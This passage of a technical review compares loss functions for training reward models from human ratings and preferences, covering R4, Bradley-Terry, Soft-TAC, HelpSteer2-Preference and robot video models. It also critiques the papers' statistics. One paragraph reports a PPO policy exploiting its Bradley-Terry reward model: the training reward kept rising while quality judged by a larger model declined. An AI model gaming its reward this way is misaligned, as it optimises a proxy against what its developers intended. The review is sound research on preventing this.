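This limit is 0.45 for three classes and 0.31 for ten. The loss only needs to be at most $\delta^2$, rather than at its minimum. Any wrong order puts at least two clips one or more positions from where they belong, so its loss is at least $2(1-\delta)^2/n$, which is more than $\delta^2$ when $\delta$ is below the limit.

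Returns that are close enough together violate the condition, however small $\varepsilon$ is. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the narrow model's soft ranks are 0.9, 1 and 1.1 instead of 0, 1 and 2, so two of them are off by 0.9. Three evenly spaced returns satisfy the condition only if neighbouring returns are at least $0.55\varepsilon$ apart.

The second theorem also applies to single draws, but training minimises an average, so a low average loss does not prove that the whole order is right. With 33 clips in each of three classes, there are 35,937 possible draws, and a given pair from neighbouring classes appears in 33 of them. If the model gets only that pair wrong, its average loss rises by about 0.0006, far below the permitted 0.2.

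Kharyal and colleagues also argue that the true reward always minimises rMSE, whereas it does not always optimise the rating likelihood. The claim about rMSE needs qualification when the ranks are soft.

Suppose four clips have true returns of 0, 0.9, 1.1 and 2, and the rater calls the first two bad and the others good. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the true reward has a loss of 0.16 on the draw with the two middle clips and an average loss of 0.04 over the four possible draws. A model that predicts 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 does better, with zero loss. Multiplying the true reward by five also brings its loss to zero. Rescaling does not help with the rating likelihood because the likelihood normalises the returns. R4 therefore has an advantage here, but it depends on the network being able to rescale its predictions.

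### Mistaken ratings

People do make mistakes, and Kharyal and colleagues analyse what happens when they do. Let $\mu(\tau)$ be the average rating that a clip would get if the rater judged it many times. The expected loss for that clip is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat R_\theta(\tau) - c(\tau))^2\bigr] = \bigl(\hat R_\theta(\tau) - \mu(\tau)\bigr)^2 + \text{Var}\bigl(c(\tau)\bigr)$$

The model cannot affect the variance, so the best rank is the average rating. The order is correct as long as better clips have higher average ratings, no matter how often individual ratings are wrong. With two classes and a fraction $\eta$ of reversed answers, the formula for pairs gives a best gap of $\varepsilon(1-2\eta)$. Reversing 20% of the answers shrinks the gap to $0.6\varepsilon$ but doesn't change its direction.

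The analysis leaves out the randomness in how R4 draws clips, as the researchers say. This omission can matter a lot, because R4 draws one clip from each class according to the rater's ratings, which may be wrong. Suppose that 1,000 clips comprise 500 awful (correctly rated 0), 300 poor (1), 190 fair (2) and 10 good (3), and that the rater's only mistake is to rate 30% of the awful clips as good. Awful clips then have an average rating of 0.9 and poor clips 1, so the condition for a correct order holds.

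But 160 clips now have the top rating, and 150 of them are awful, so the top-rated clip is awful in 94% of the draws. Awful clips are drawn with a rating of 3 almost as often as with a rating of 0, and their average rating across the draws is 1.45. If the model gives equal returns to clips of equal quality and widely separated returns to clips of different quality, the correct order has an average loss of 1.99. Ranking awful clips between poor and fair ones lowers the loss to 1.55. Training would therefore favour a reward model that prefers awful behaviour to poor behaviour.

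A rater this confused would be unusual. If every mistaken rating is one class too high or too low, with equal probability, and fewer than half the ratings are mistaken, the average ratings in the draws stay in the right order. But unbalanced classes are normal with human raters, and the guarantee for noisy ratings does not cover them.

The noise experiment uses the mild kind of mistake, moving ratings up or down by one class. On the pole-balancing task, the rating likelihood failed with 10% of the ratings moved. Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 degraded slowly and reached a comparable result with 80% moved, so its advantage lies between those levels. Errors that go up as often as down also leave the average rating of the middle classes unchanged, which suits an objective that fits averages.

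### Recorded data with simulated ratings

The cleanest comparison of the two losses uses recorded trajectories from three simulated robots: an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher), a cart that balances a double pole, and a running robot (Half Cheetah). A program rated the trajectories by their true returns and kept an equal number in each class. Kharyal and colleagues trained reward models with each loss under the same procedure, then trained an agent on each model. They repeated this five times per task. The area under the learning curve is higher when the agent learns faster.

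| Task and measure | R4 | Rating likelihood | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, final return | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 |
| Reacher, area | −10,331 | −18,864 | 0.053 |
| Double pole, final return | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.311 |
| Double pole, area | 441,943 | 206,677 | 0.002 |
| Half Cheetah, final return | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 |
| Half Cheetah, area | 282,021 | 75,385 | 0.015 |

R4 has the better average in every row. The paper's text reports a significant advantage on all three tasks, with $p < 0.03$, but neither Reacher p-value is below 0.03. If a win on either measure counts, the usual threshold of 0.05 should also drop to 0.025 to correct for testing twice. Only the double pole and Half Cheetah results meet that threshold.

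The coefficient $k$ is a bigger uncertainty. Kharyal and colleagues do not report its value here either, and the comparison could depend on it. Anyone building on these results should look up the value in the code and, ideally, rerun the baseline with several values of $k$.

The same goes for the test of class counts. On Reacher, R4 did about equally well with different numbers of classes, while the rating likelihood varied a lot. With a fixed $k$, the rating likelihood becomes less decisive as the number of classes grows, which would contribute to that variation. Having no $k$ to retune is still a practical advantage of R4, though it does have $\varepsilon$.

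### Learning alongside the agent

In the second set of experiments, the reward model and the agent trained at the same time, and a program rated new clips from time to time. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with the rating likelihood and with three methods that learn from comparisons: PEBBLE, in which the agent explores before any feedback is given; SURF, which adds artificial training pairs; and QPA, which uses comparisons of the agent's recent behaviour. Every method got the same number of ratings or comparisons. Each comparison covers two clips, so the comparison methods had twice as many clips to learn from as R4. The table gives the average true return at the end of training.

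| Task | R4 | Rating likelihood | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

On the two Quadruped tasks, R4 and the rating likelihood are statistically tied. On the other four tasks, R4 has the highest average, and the paper reports a statistically significant improvement over every baseline, using a threshold of 0.0125 to account for four comparisons per task.

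Those significance tests look too favourable. The printed p-values for final return are consistent with about 50 observations per method, but each method had five runs, and measurements from the same run are not independent. For R4 against QPA on the walking task, the paper gives $p = 0.005$. With five observations, the same averages and spreads give about 0.4, and Humanoid is the only task where R4 still clearly beats all four baselines.

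The tests of learning speed do fit five observations, and they agree. According to the text, R4 learned significantly faster than all baselines on three tasks, but in the printed tables it passes the 0.0125 threshold against all four baselines only on Humanoid. Five runs can easily miss a real difference, and the averages favour R4 in most cells, but these results support a weaker claim than the paper makes.

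R4 also had advantages that the baselines lacked. It collected more of its feedback early in training and chose a third of its clips from those with the highest predicted returns. Its rating scale also changed during training. On the walking task, the scale had 16 classes for the first 40 ratings, with especially fine distinctions among poor clips, and 10 classes after that.

Kharyal and colleagues checked some of this. When they gave the baselines the early feedback schedule, the baselines' performance stayed about the same or fell. R4 did about as well on two of three tasks without the schedule and the clip selection. They report no such test for the changing classes. An untrained agent needs fine distinctions among bad clips, and these would probably help the rating likelihood as well.

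The baseline's return of 77 on the walking task is another reason for caution. Rose and colleagues, who include developers of the rating likelihood, reported returns of at least 839 for it on Walker at every $k$ they tried. Differences in the amount of feedback, the length of training or the exact task may explain the gap, but the baseline may also not have been set up well.

### Eight human raters

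The human study also used recorded clips, so neither the feedback schedule nor the selection of clips can explain the results. Of the eight participants, seven rated clips of Reacher and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forwards. They could replay clips, skip those they were unsure about and extend the scale when a clip was worse than any they had seen so far. For each person and method, Kharyal and colleagues trained five reward models on 100 of that person's ratings.

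| Task | R4, final return | Rating likelihood, final return | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 | 0.005 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 | 0.006 |

R4 also learned faster, with p-values of 0.006 and 0.001. The Reacher statistics are consistent with five observations per method, although seven people rated that task. If anything, this discrepancy would make the test too cautious. On Reacher, agents did only slightly worse with human ratings than with simulated ones.

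This is the best evidence for R4 so far, because the raters were real people whose ratings didn't always match the simulator's true returns. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. But they weren't typical members of the public, since six of the eight listed artificial intelligence, machine learning or reinforcement learning as their expertise. The instructions also gave them a rough ranking of behaviour. For Hopper, it ran from falling over at once, through briefly standing and a single hop, to several hops in a row. Raters who follow such a list will be more consistent than people who rely only on their own taste.

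The study also does not show that ranking caused R4's advantage. The participants' ratings were spread very unevenly across classes, and R4's draws balance the classes automatically. A fair comparison would use a rating likelihood with balanced batches, as in Luu and colleagues' version, and a tuned $k$, but the study did not include one. In the experiments with recorded data and simulated ratings, the classes were already balanced, so R4's advantage there must have another source.

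### Measuring and training agreement with the rater

One way to judge a reward model without training an agent is to count how often it agrees with a person about pairs of clips. The trajectory alignment coefficient does this with Kendall's tau-b, another standard measure of rank agreement:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward model and the person agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that only the reward model ties, and $Y_0$ is the number that only the person ties. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. For the swapped model it is 1/3, since two of its three pairs are in the right order.

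Kharyal and colleagues computed the coefficient on the trajectories from three of their online tasks, with the true reward in place of a person.

| Task | R4 | Rating likelihood | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Cheetah, run | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid, stand | 0.63 | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

R4 leads on two tasks. On Cheetah, PEBBLE's reward model agrees with the true reward much better than R4's does, but the agent trained on R4's model earned 748, compared with 464 for the agent trained on PEBBLE's. The coefficient used to measure agreement doesn't reflect the size of the gaps between returns. It also covers behaviour from the whole of training, while an agent needs guidance about what it can currently do.

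The same mismatch appears in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, where 11 reinforcement learning practitioners tuned the reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Seeing the coefficient after each change helped six of them tune better rewards, whose agents landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five ($p = 0.04$). But one participant's reward had a coefficient of 0.61 and its agents never landed on the pad, while another's had 0.62 and its agents always did. The simulator's own reward also scored only 0.62 and produced perfect landings.

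The paper goes on to turn the coefficient into a loss, Soft-TAC. If $g$ is the predicted return of the preferred clip minus that of the other, the loss for the pair is

$$\ell = 1 - \tanh(\alpha g)$$

As the coefficient $\alpha$ grows, the average loss approaches one, minus the share of correctly ordered pairs, plus the share of incorrectly ordered pairs. The paper proves that, in this limit, Soft-TAC has the same kind of completeness and minimality as R4.

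A standard identity shows what this loss is:

$$1 - \tanh(\alpha g) = 2\Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\alpha g}}\Bigr)$$

The fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability of the observed answer with $\beta = 2\alpha$. Soft-TAC is therefore the mean absolute error of the Bradley-Terry model, the same replacement for cross-entropy that Luu and colleagues made for rating classes. As with their loss, it tolerates noise because the losses for the two possible answers always add up to 2, as the proof by Ghosh and colleagues requires. The two-class rMSE meets that condition only when the ranks are exact.

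Like rMSE, Soft-TAC hardly corrects a badly misordered pair. At $\alpha = 1$, the size of its gradient is 1 at a gap of 0 and 0.07 at a gap of −2. It also depends on units, as rMSE does. In the running example, the swapped model has the lower loss at $\alpha = 1$ (0.69 against 0.87), but the narrow model has the lower loss at $\alpha = 10$ (0.17 against 0.67). The experiments fix $\alpha$ at 1 to match the cross-entropy baseline's coefficient of 1, but by the identity above, $\alpha = 1$ corresponds to $\beta = 2$.

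*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tests Soft-TAC on pairs built from the human ratings that Kharyal and colleagues released. For Reacher, about 159 ratings per person gave an average of 9,900 pairs. Agents trained with Soft-TAC on Reacher finished with an average return of −23.3, against −30.6 for the Bradley-Terry likelihood ($p = 0.055$). Soft-TAC did better for six of the seven raters, but one rater accounts for more than 60% of the total improvement. On Hopper there was no real difference, with returns of 1,011 for Soft-TAC and 991 for Bradley-Terry. The paper did not test R4, and R4's own results on these ratings come from a different training setup, so the two papers don't show which loss works better on them.

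Soft-TAC's clearest advantage was in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. A program labeled the faster of two recorded laps as preferred, and the reward model learned one weight, for progress along the track, while the other parts of the reward stayed fixed. Training with the Bradley-Terry likelihood produced a weight of 0.5, and training with Soft-TAC produced a weight of about 7. The resulting agents averaged 277.7 seconds a lap with Bradley-Terry and 270.7 with Soft-TAC.

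Yet the two reward models ordered the laps almost equally well, with coefficients of 0.965 and 0.97. The agents differed because the models gave progress different weights relative to the fixed parts of the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry likelihood, the size of this weight depends on the misordered pairs, and a few pairs that stayed misordered kept it small. Such pairs have little effect on Soft-TAC, so its weight kept growing. A large weight on progress happens to suit a driver who only has to be fast.

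## Likelihood and regression compared on matched language-model data

A fair test of squared error against the Bradley-Terry likelihood needs human ratings and human comparisons of the same behaviour. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both for language models' responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. These responses take the place of trajectories here.

The data build on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Annotators rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained their choice in writing. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie. Three to five people judged most pairs.

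To clean the preferences, the researchers averaged the three most similar answers for each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three answers differed widely, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by a weighted kappa that is 1 when everyone agrees, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Part of that rise is automatic, because discarding the answers that differ most raises agreement regardless of why they differed.

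The preferences mostly follow the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between preference strength and the difference in helpfulness. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to record such differences, so the preferences contain information that the ratings lack.

The amounts of data are less closely matched than the prompts. The regression models made two passes over ratings of roughly 20,000 responses, while the Bradley-Terry models made only one pass over 6,766 training pairs because they overfitted with longer training.

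### Where the strength of a preference enters

Every reward model in the comparison starts from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open chatbot model, and adds a linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into a score. The regression models minimise the squared error between this score and the rating. One version predicts all five attributes and combines the predictions, and another predicts only helpfulness.

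For the pairs, Wang and colleagues compared three losses. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the preferred response minus that of the other, $F$ the logistic function, and $m$ the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

$$L_{\text{plain}} = -\ln F(\Delta), \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\ln F(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\ln F(\Delta)$$

The plain loss is the Bradley-Terry likelihood with $\beta = 1$ and ignores the strength. The margin loss demands a wider gap for a stronger preference. The scaled loss, which the researchers introduced, has the same effect as repeating a pair $m$ times in the data. They illustrate the difference with a few cases:

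| Predicted gap and human answer | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 3, slightly better | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Gap of 1, much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| Gap of −1, slightly better | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| Gap of −3, much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss penalises a correctly ordered pair with too small a gap (the second row) exactly as much as a pair in the wrong order (the third row). The researchers suspect that this pushes the model away from predictions it already has right. That cannot happen for a single pair, because the gradient always widens the gap in the preferred direction. The harm would have to come from the model widening the gaps of correctly ordered pairs at the expense of pairs still in the wrong order.

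Both losses treat the strength labels as quantities. The margin loss assumes equal steps between the three labels, as squared error does for ratings, while the scaled loss assumes that a "much better" label should have three times the influence of a "slightly better" one. This influence matters only when answers conflict. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between certain pairs, so it gives them all the same reward gap, and the first response is much better in 70% of them and slightly worse in the rest. The plain loss is then lowest at a gap of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.85, and the scaled loss at $\ln(2.1/0.3)$, or 1.95.

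None of the three losses puts an upper limit on the gap for pairs labelled "slightly better". $F(\Delta - m)$ is the probability that a rater with logistic noise perceives a gap of *at least* $m$, so a huge gap fits that label almost perfectly. Two remedies would keep the order of the labels and limit the gap. The ordered logit that Baur and colleagues use for ratings would give each strength its own interval of perceived gaps. Fractional labels would extend the (½, ½) label that Christiano and colleagues used for ties. If "slightly better" counts as (0.75, 0.25), the plain loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10.

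### A near tie on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues scored the reward models on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of pairs that a model ranks correctly, averaged over four categories (chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning), so random guessing would score 50.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 |
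| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then margin Bradley-Terry | 93.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model differ by 0.3 points. The researchers conclude that the choice of objective matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the annotation, including preference strength.

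A difference of 0.3 is too small to favour either objective. If all tasks counted equally, a score near 93 would have a sampling error of about half a point. The researchers chose the checkpoint of each model that scored highest on RewardBench, so every score is probably a little too high. When they removed 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench and retrained the best model in the table, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3, a larger change than the gap between the two objectives.

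Cleaning the data had a larger effect. The same two-stage training scored 92.7 without the filter for disagreement, and using all the annotations instead of the three most similar lowered the score to 92.3.

Combining the objectives raised the regression model's score from 93.0 to 93.7. To check whether the Bradley-Terry loss itself caused the gain, the researchers converted the original ratings into pairs and trained the regression model further on those, with the same scaled loss. It scored 92.9, no better than before, so the gain came from the new human judgements and not from the loss as such.

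Training in the reverse order, with regression starting from the scaled Bradley-Terry model, reached only 92.2, which is lower than regression alone. The researchers point to the range of the scores, which ran from −33.5 to 2.7 in their final Bradley-Terry model, while the ratings run from 0 to 4. Regression that starts from such scores begins with very large errors.

A regression model's score of 3 means "mostly helpful", so someone selecting training data can use the model to discard every response below a threshold, which they can't do with a Bradley-Terry model.

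Extrapolating the change in weights between the regression model and the combined model raised the score further, to 94.1. On 1 October 2024 that was the highest of more than 140 models on the public leaderboard, just ahead of a competitor with 93.8. The ranking is now out of date, and even then it partly reflected who had labelled the test. On difficult chat, the model scored within 2.2 points of this competitor on the subsets labelled by humans, but 10.8 to 19.2 points lower on those labelled by GPT-4. Later researchers report RewardBench alongside other tests, such as RM-Bench, on which the same reward models can score far lower.

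### From the reward model to the chatbot

Accuracy at ranking fixed pairs of responses is only a proxy for how well a reward model works in training. Wang and colleagues used the reward model that scored 94.1 to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct further and tested the result on Arena Hard, where a GPT-4 model compares answers to 500 difficult prompts with those of an older GPT-4. The win rate rose from 55.7% to 85.0% with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, but only to 58.6% with the more elaborate PPO. Both runs used the same reward model, so the result depended heavily on the choice of algorithm.

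REINFORCE, as they used it, samples four responses to each prompt and compares the reward of each with the average of the other three, so a constant added to all of a prompt's rewards cancels out. PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward, which has to learn how the reward level varies between prompts. This may be harder with scores from a Bradley-Terry model than with scores from a regression model. The researchers themselves attribute the result to bias and instability in the second network.

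The experiment did not include training a chatbot on the matched regression model, so it cannot show which objective produces the better policy. In the nearest comparison, a chatbot trained with PPO on an older regression model scored 49.3% on Arena Hard, lower than before training. But that reward model had a different base model and scored only 88.8 on RewardBench, so the objective is one of several possible causes of the drop.

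Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on pairs without a separate reward model, gives clearer evidence about the data. On Arena Hard, training on the collected preferences gave a win rate of 52.8%, and training on pairs converted from ratings gave 47.7%. On AlpacaEval, another test with a GPT-4 judge, the length-adjusted win rates were 40.4% and 32.6%. The plain, margin and scaled DPO losses had nearly equal win rates on Arena Hard, at 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%, so the advantage of scaling on RewardBench did not carry over.

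### When the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best response. If so, the Bradley-Terry probabilities and the values of the ratings may not matter much.

The proposed alternative splits each comparison into two examples, one response labelled "won" and the other "lost", and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response, without using score differences. The reward is the log-odds of winning. A pair can be ordered wrongly only if the classifier mislabels at least one of the two responses, so reducing classification errors lowers the upper bound on ordering errors.

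The classifier's scores depend on the opponents each response faces. If all the responses to a prompt face opponents of similar quality, better responses win more often, so the classifier still ranks them correctly within that prompt. But a mediocre response also wins often when its prompt attracts terrible answers, so its score will be too high compared with scores for other prompts.

Sun and colleagues tested the approach in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models, two datasets, three methods of sampling responses, six levels of annotation noise, three types of reward model, four settings for the availability of annotations and five random seeds. They conclude that the classifiers are statistically effective and more flexible than the Bradley-Terry model, since any standard classifier can be used. This supports their claim that the Bradley-Terry form is unnecessary, which is a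 weaker claim than saying it is inferior.

They also explain why the Bradley-Terry model has to be combined with a neural network in this setting. In a public contest between 130 chatbots, each chatbot took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average, enough to estimate its score directly. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so the network has to estimate its score from its resemblance to other responses. Under smoothness assumptions, the researchers prove that such a network recovers the true reward up to a constant. Their error bound for the gap between two responses contains the factor $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is about the probability of preferring the first. The factor is 4 for an even pair and 101 for a pair on which 99% of people agree, so comparisons between responses with similar rewards give the most information about the size of the gap.

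The longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), attributes noise in the labels to differences between annotators, each of whom has a fixed bias for or against each response and always gives the same answer. If the difference between an annotator's biases toward two responses follows a logistic distribution across annotators, the share who prefer one response follows the Bradley-Terry formula. The Bradley-Terry model uses disagreement between annotators to estimate the size of reward gaps. Cleaning HelpSteer2-Preference removed most of that disagreement, which may be why adding preference strength helped there.

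Whether order is enough depends on how the reward model will be used. It is enough for best-of-n sampling, in which a chatbot writes several responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning for chatbots usually also penalises the policy $\pi$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best policy for a prompt $x$ chooses a response $y$ with probability

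$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\lambda}$$

For two responses that are equally likely under the starting model, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, stretching their reward difference from 1 to 3 raises the share of the better one from 73% to 95%, although their order stays the same. Rewards affect the policy only through their differences within a prompt, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change it.

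### Training both objectives at once

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines both objectives by training one network with two outputs and adding their losses. One output learns from preference pairs using the plain Bradley-Terry likelihood, and the other learns from attribute ratings using squared error.

They link the objectives with a bound. If the predicted scores have a small mean squared error, the Bradley-Terry probabilities computed from them must be close to the true ones:

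$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|P_\theta - P^*\bigr| \le \tfrac14\sqrt{2\,\text{MSE}}$$

The factor ¼ is the steepest slope of the logistic function. The factor $\sqrt2$ is too small when one response's score is too high and the other's is too low. Replacing it with 2 covers that case and bounds the average error in the probabilities by half the RMSE, so an RMSE of 0.2 keeps that error at 0.1 or less.

The bound holds in only one direction, since a Bradley-Terry model can predict every preference correctly while its scores are far from the ratings. It also does not guarantee the right order unless the errors are small compared with the gaps between ratings. In the running example, the bound is 0.40 for the swapped model and 0.58 for the narrow model, although only the narrow model has the right order.

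The experiments give a more practical reason to combine the losses. The table shows RewardBench scores for each output, trained alone and jointly. "Large" means 400,000 pairs plus UltraFeedback (a set of ratings by GPT-4), and "small" means 40,000 pairs plus HelpSteer2.

| Base model and data | Bradley-Terry, alone | Bradley-Terry, joint | Regression, alone | Regression, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
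| Gemma 2B, large | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, small | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, large | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, small | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Joint training improved both outputs in every case. It also gave the network more data, because each separate model was trained on only the pairs or only the ratings. The table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the extra data. It also isn't a fair comparison of the objectives, because the pairs and the ratings come from different sources.

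Zhang and colleagues ran a more closely matched comparison on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, using pairs made from the UltraFeedback ratings. Bradley-Terry alone scored 52.9 and regression alone 50.0, while the two outputs of a joint model trained with both losses scored 56.4 and 56.3. Adding the second loss helped here without any new judgements, whereas converted ratings added nothing in the HelpSteer2 experiment. The models' starting points may explain the difference. The 70-billion-parameter model had already learned most of what it could from the ratings, while these small models were barely better than guessing.

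Policies were also trained on the reward models' scores and then evaluated by a larger reward model in place of human judges. In one PPO experiment with Gemma, a policy trained on the Bradley-Terry model alone improved at first on the larger model's scores and then got worse, even as the reward it was trained on kept rising. Policies trained on the joint model kept improving. This suggests that ratings on several attributes make a reward harder to exploit, though the larger model was itself fitted to preferences from the same collection as the training pairs.

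Averaging two separately trained models was less reliable. It helped with PPO, but in best-of-n sampling it did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone because the regression model was so weak.

### Scores that must compare across problems

On computer code, squared error seems to work much better than likelihood. In *MARTI-MARS²*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models to choose between candidate programs, both starting from an existing reward model. They ran each program against hidden tests and labelled it 1 if it passed them all and 0 otherwise. One reward model minimised $(F(\hat r_\theta) - \text{label})^2$. The other minimised the plain Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of a passing and a failing program for the same problem.

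The main measure was the AUC, the chance that a random passing program scores higher than a random failing one.

| Reward model | AUC, programs from untrained agents | AUC, programs from trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.2% | 73.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 67.4% | 66.7% |
| Squared error | 78.7% | 79.3% |

The labels suit squared error unusually well. With only two classes, there is no spacing between rating levels to get wrong, and the prediction that minimizes expected loss is the probability that the program passes. Hidden tests also label programs consistently, whereas human raters can tire or change their standards.

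But the AUC appears to pool programs from all 175 problems, which would put the Bradley-Terry model at a disadvantage. Suppose half the programs are for an easy problem, where 80% are correct, and half are for a hard one, where 20% are. A reward model that gives every program for the easy problem the same high score and every program for the hard problem the same low score has a pooled AUC of 80%, though it is useless for choosing between programs for either problem. A model that orders the programs for each problem perfectly, but scores every program for the hard problem above every program for the easy one, has a pooled AUC of only 36%.

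Learning which problems are hard lowers the squared-error loss, but it does not lower the Bradley-Terry loss when each training pair comes from a single problem. In use, however, the reward model only has to pick the best of several programs for one problem, and *MARTI-MARS²* does not compare the two losses on that task. An AUC computed within each problem and then averaged would be a fairer test.

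### Two videos at once

Both objectives score each response separately. A model could instead take two responses together and predict which is better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) use this approach for robot videos in *ROBOMETER*. Their model takes an instruction and a video and predicts, frame by frame, how much of the task is complete. During training, it also takes pairs of videos and predicts which one carries out the instruction better.

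The researchers paired successes with failures, videos of the right task with videos of another, and normal recordings with partly rewound ones, so no person had to compare these videos. The comparisons let the model learn from failed attempts, whose progress nobody had labelled.

The researchers replaced the direct comparison with a Bradley-Terry loss, which scores each video separately, and measured how well the models ordered failed, partly successful and successful attempts on unfamiliar robots and scenes. Kendall's tau was 0.64 with the direct comparison and 0.33 with Bradley-Terry. A model trained on progress labels alone reached about 0.3, so the Bradley-Terry loss added very little. The researchers argue that the direct comparison works better because the network can match details of one video against the other, while the Bradley-Terry loss compares only their scores.

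On HelpSteer2-Preference the result was the opposite. A model that took both responses as input and selected the better one scored 90.0 on RewardBench, below even the plain Bradley-Terry model's 91.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that comparing two responses in one step is harder than scoring each. The two experiments also used the comparison differently. In the language-model test, it was the final output. In the robot test, Liang and colleagues used it as an extra training task for a network that also learned progress from labels, and the robot's reward came from the network's progress predictions on a single video.
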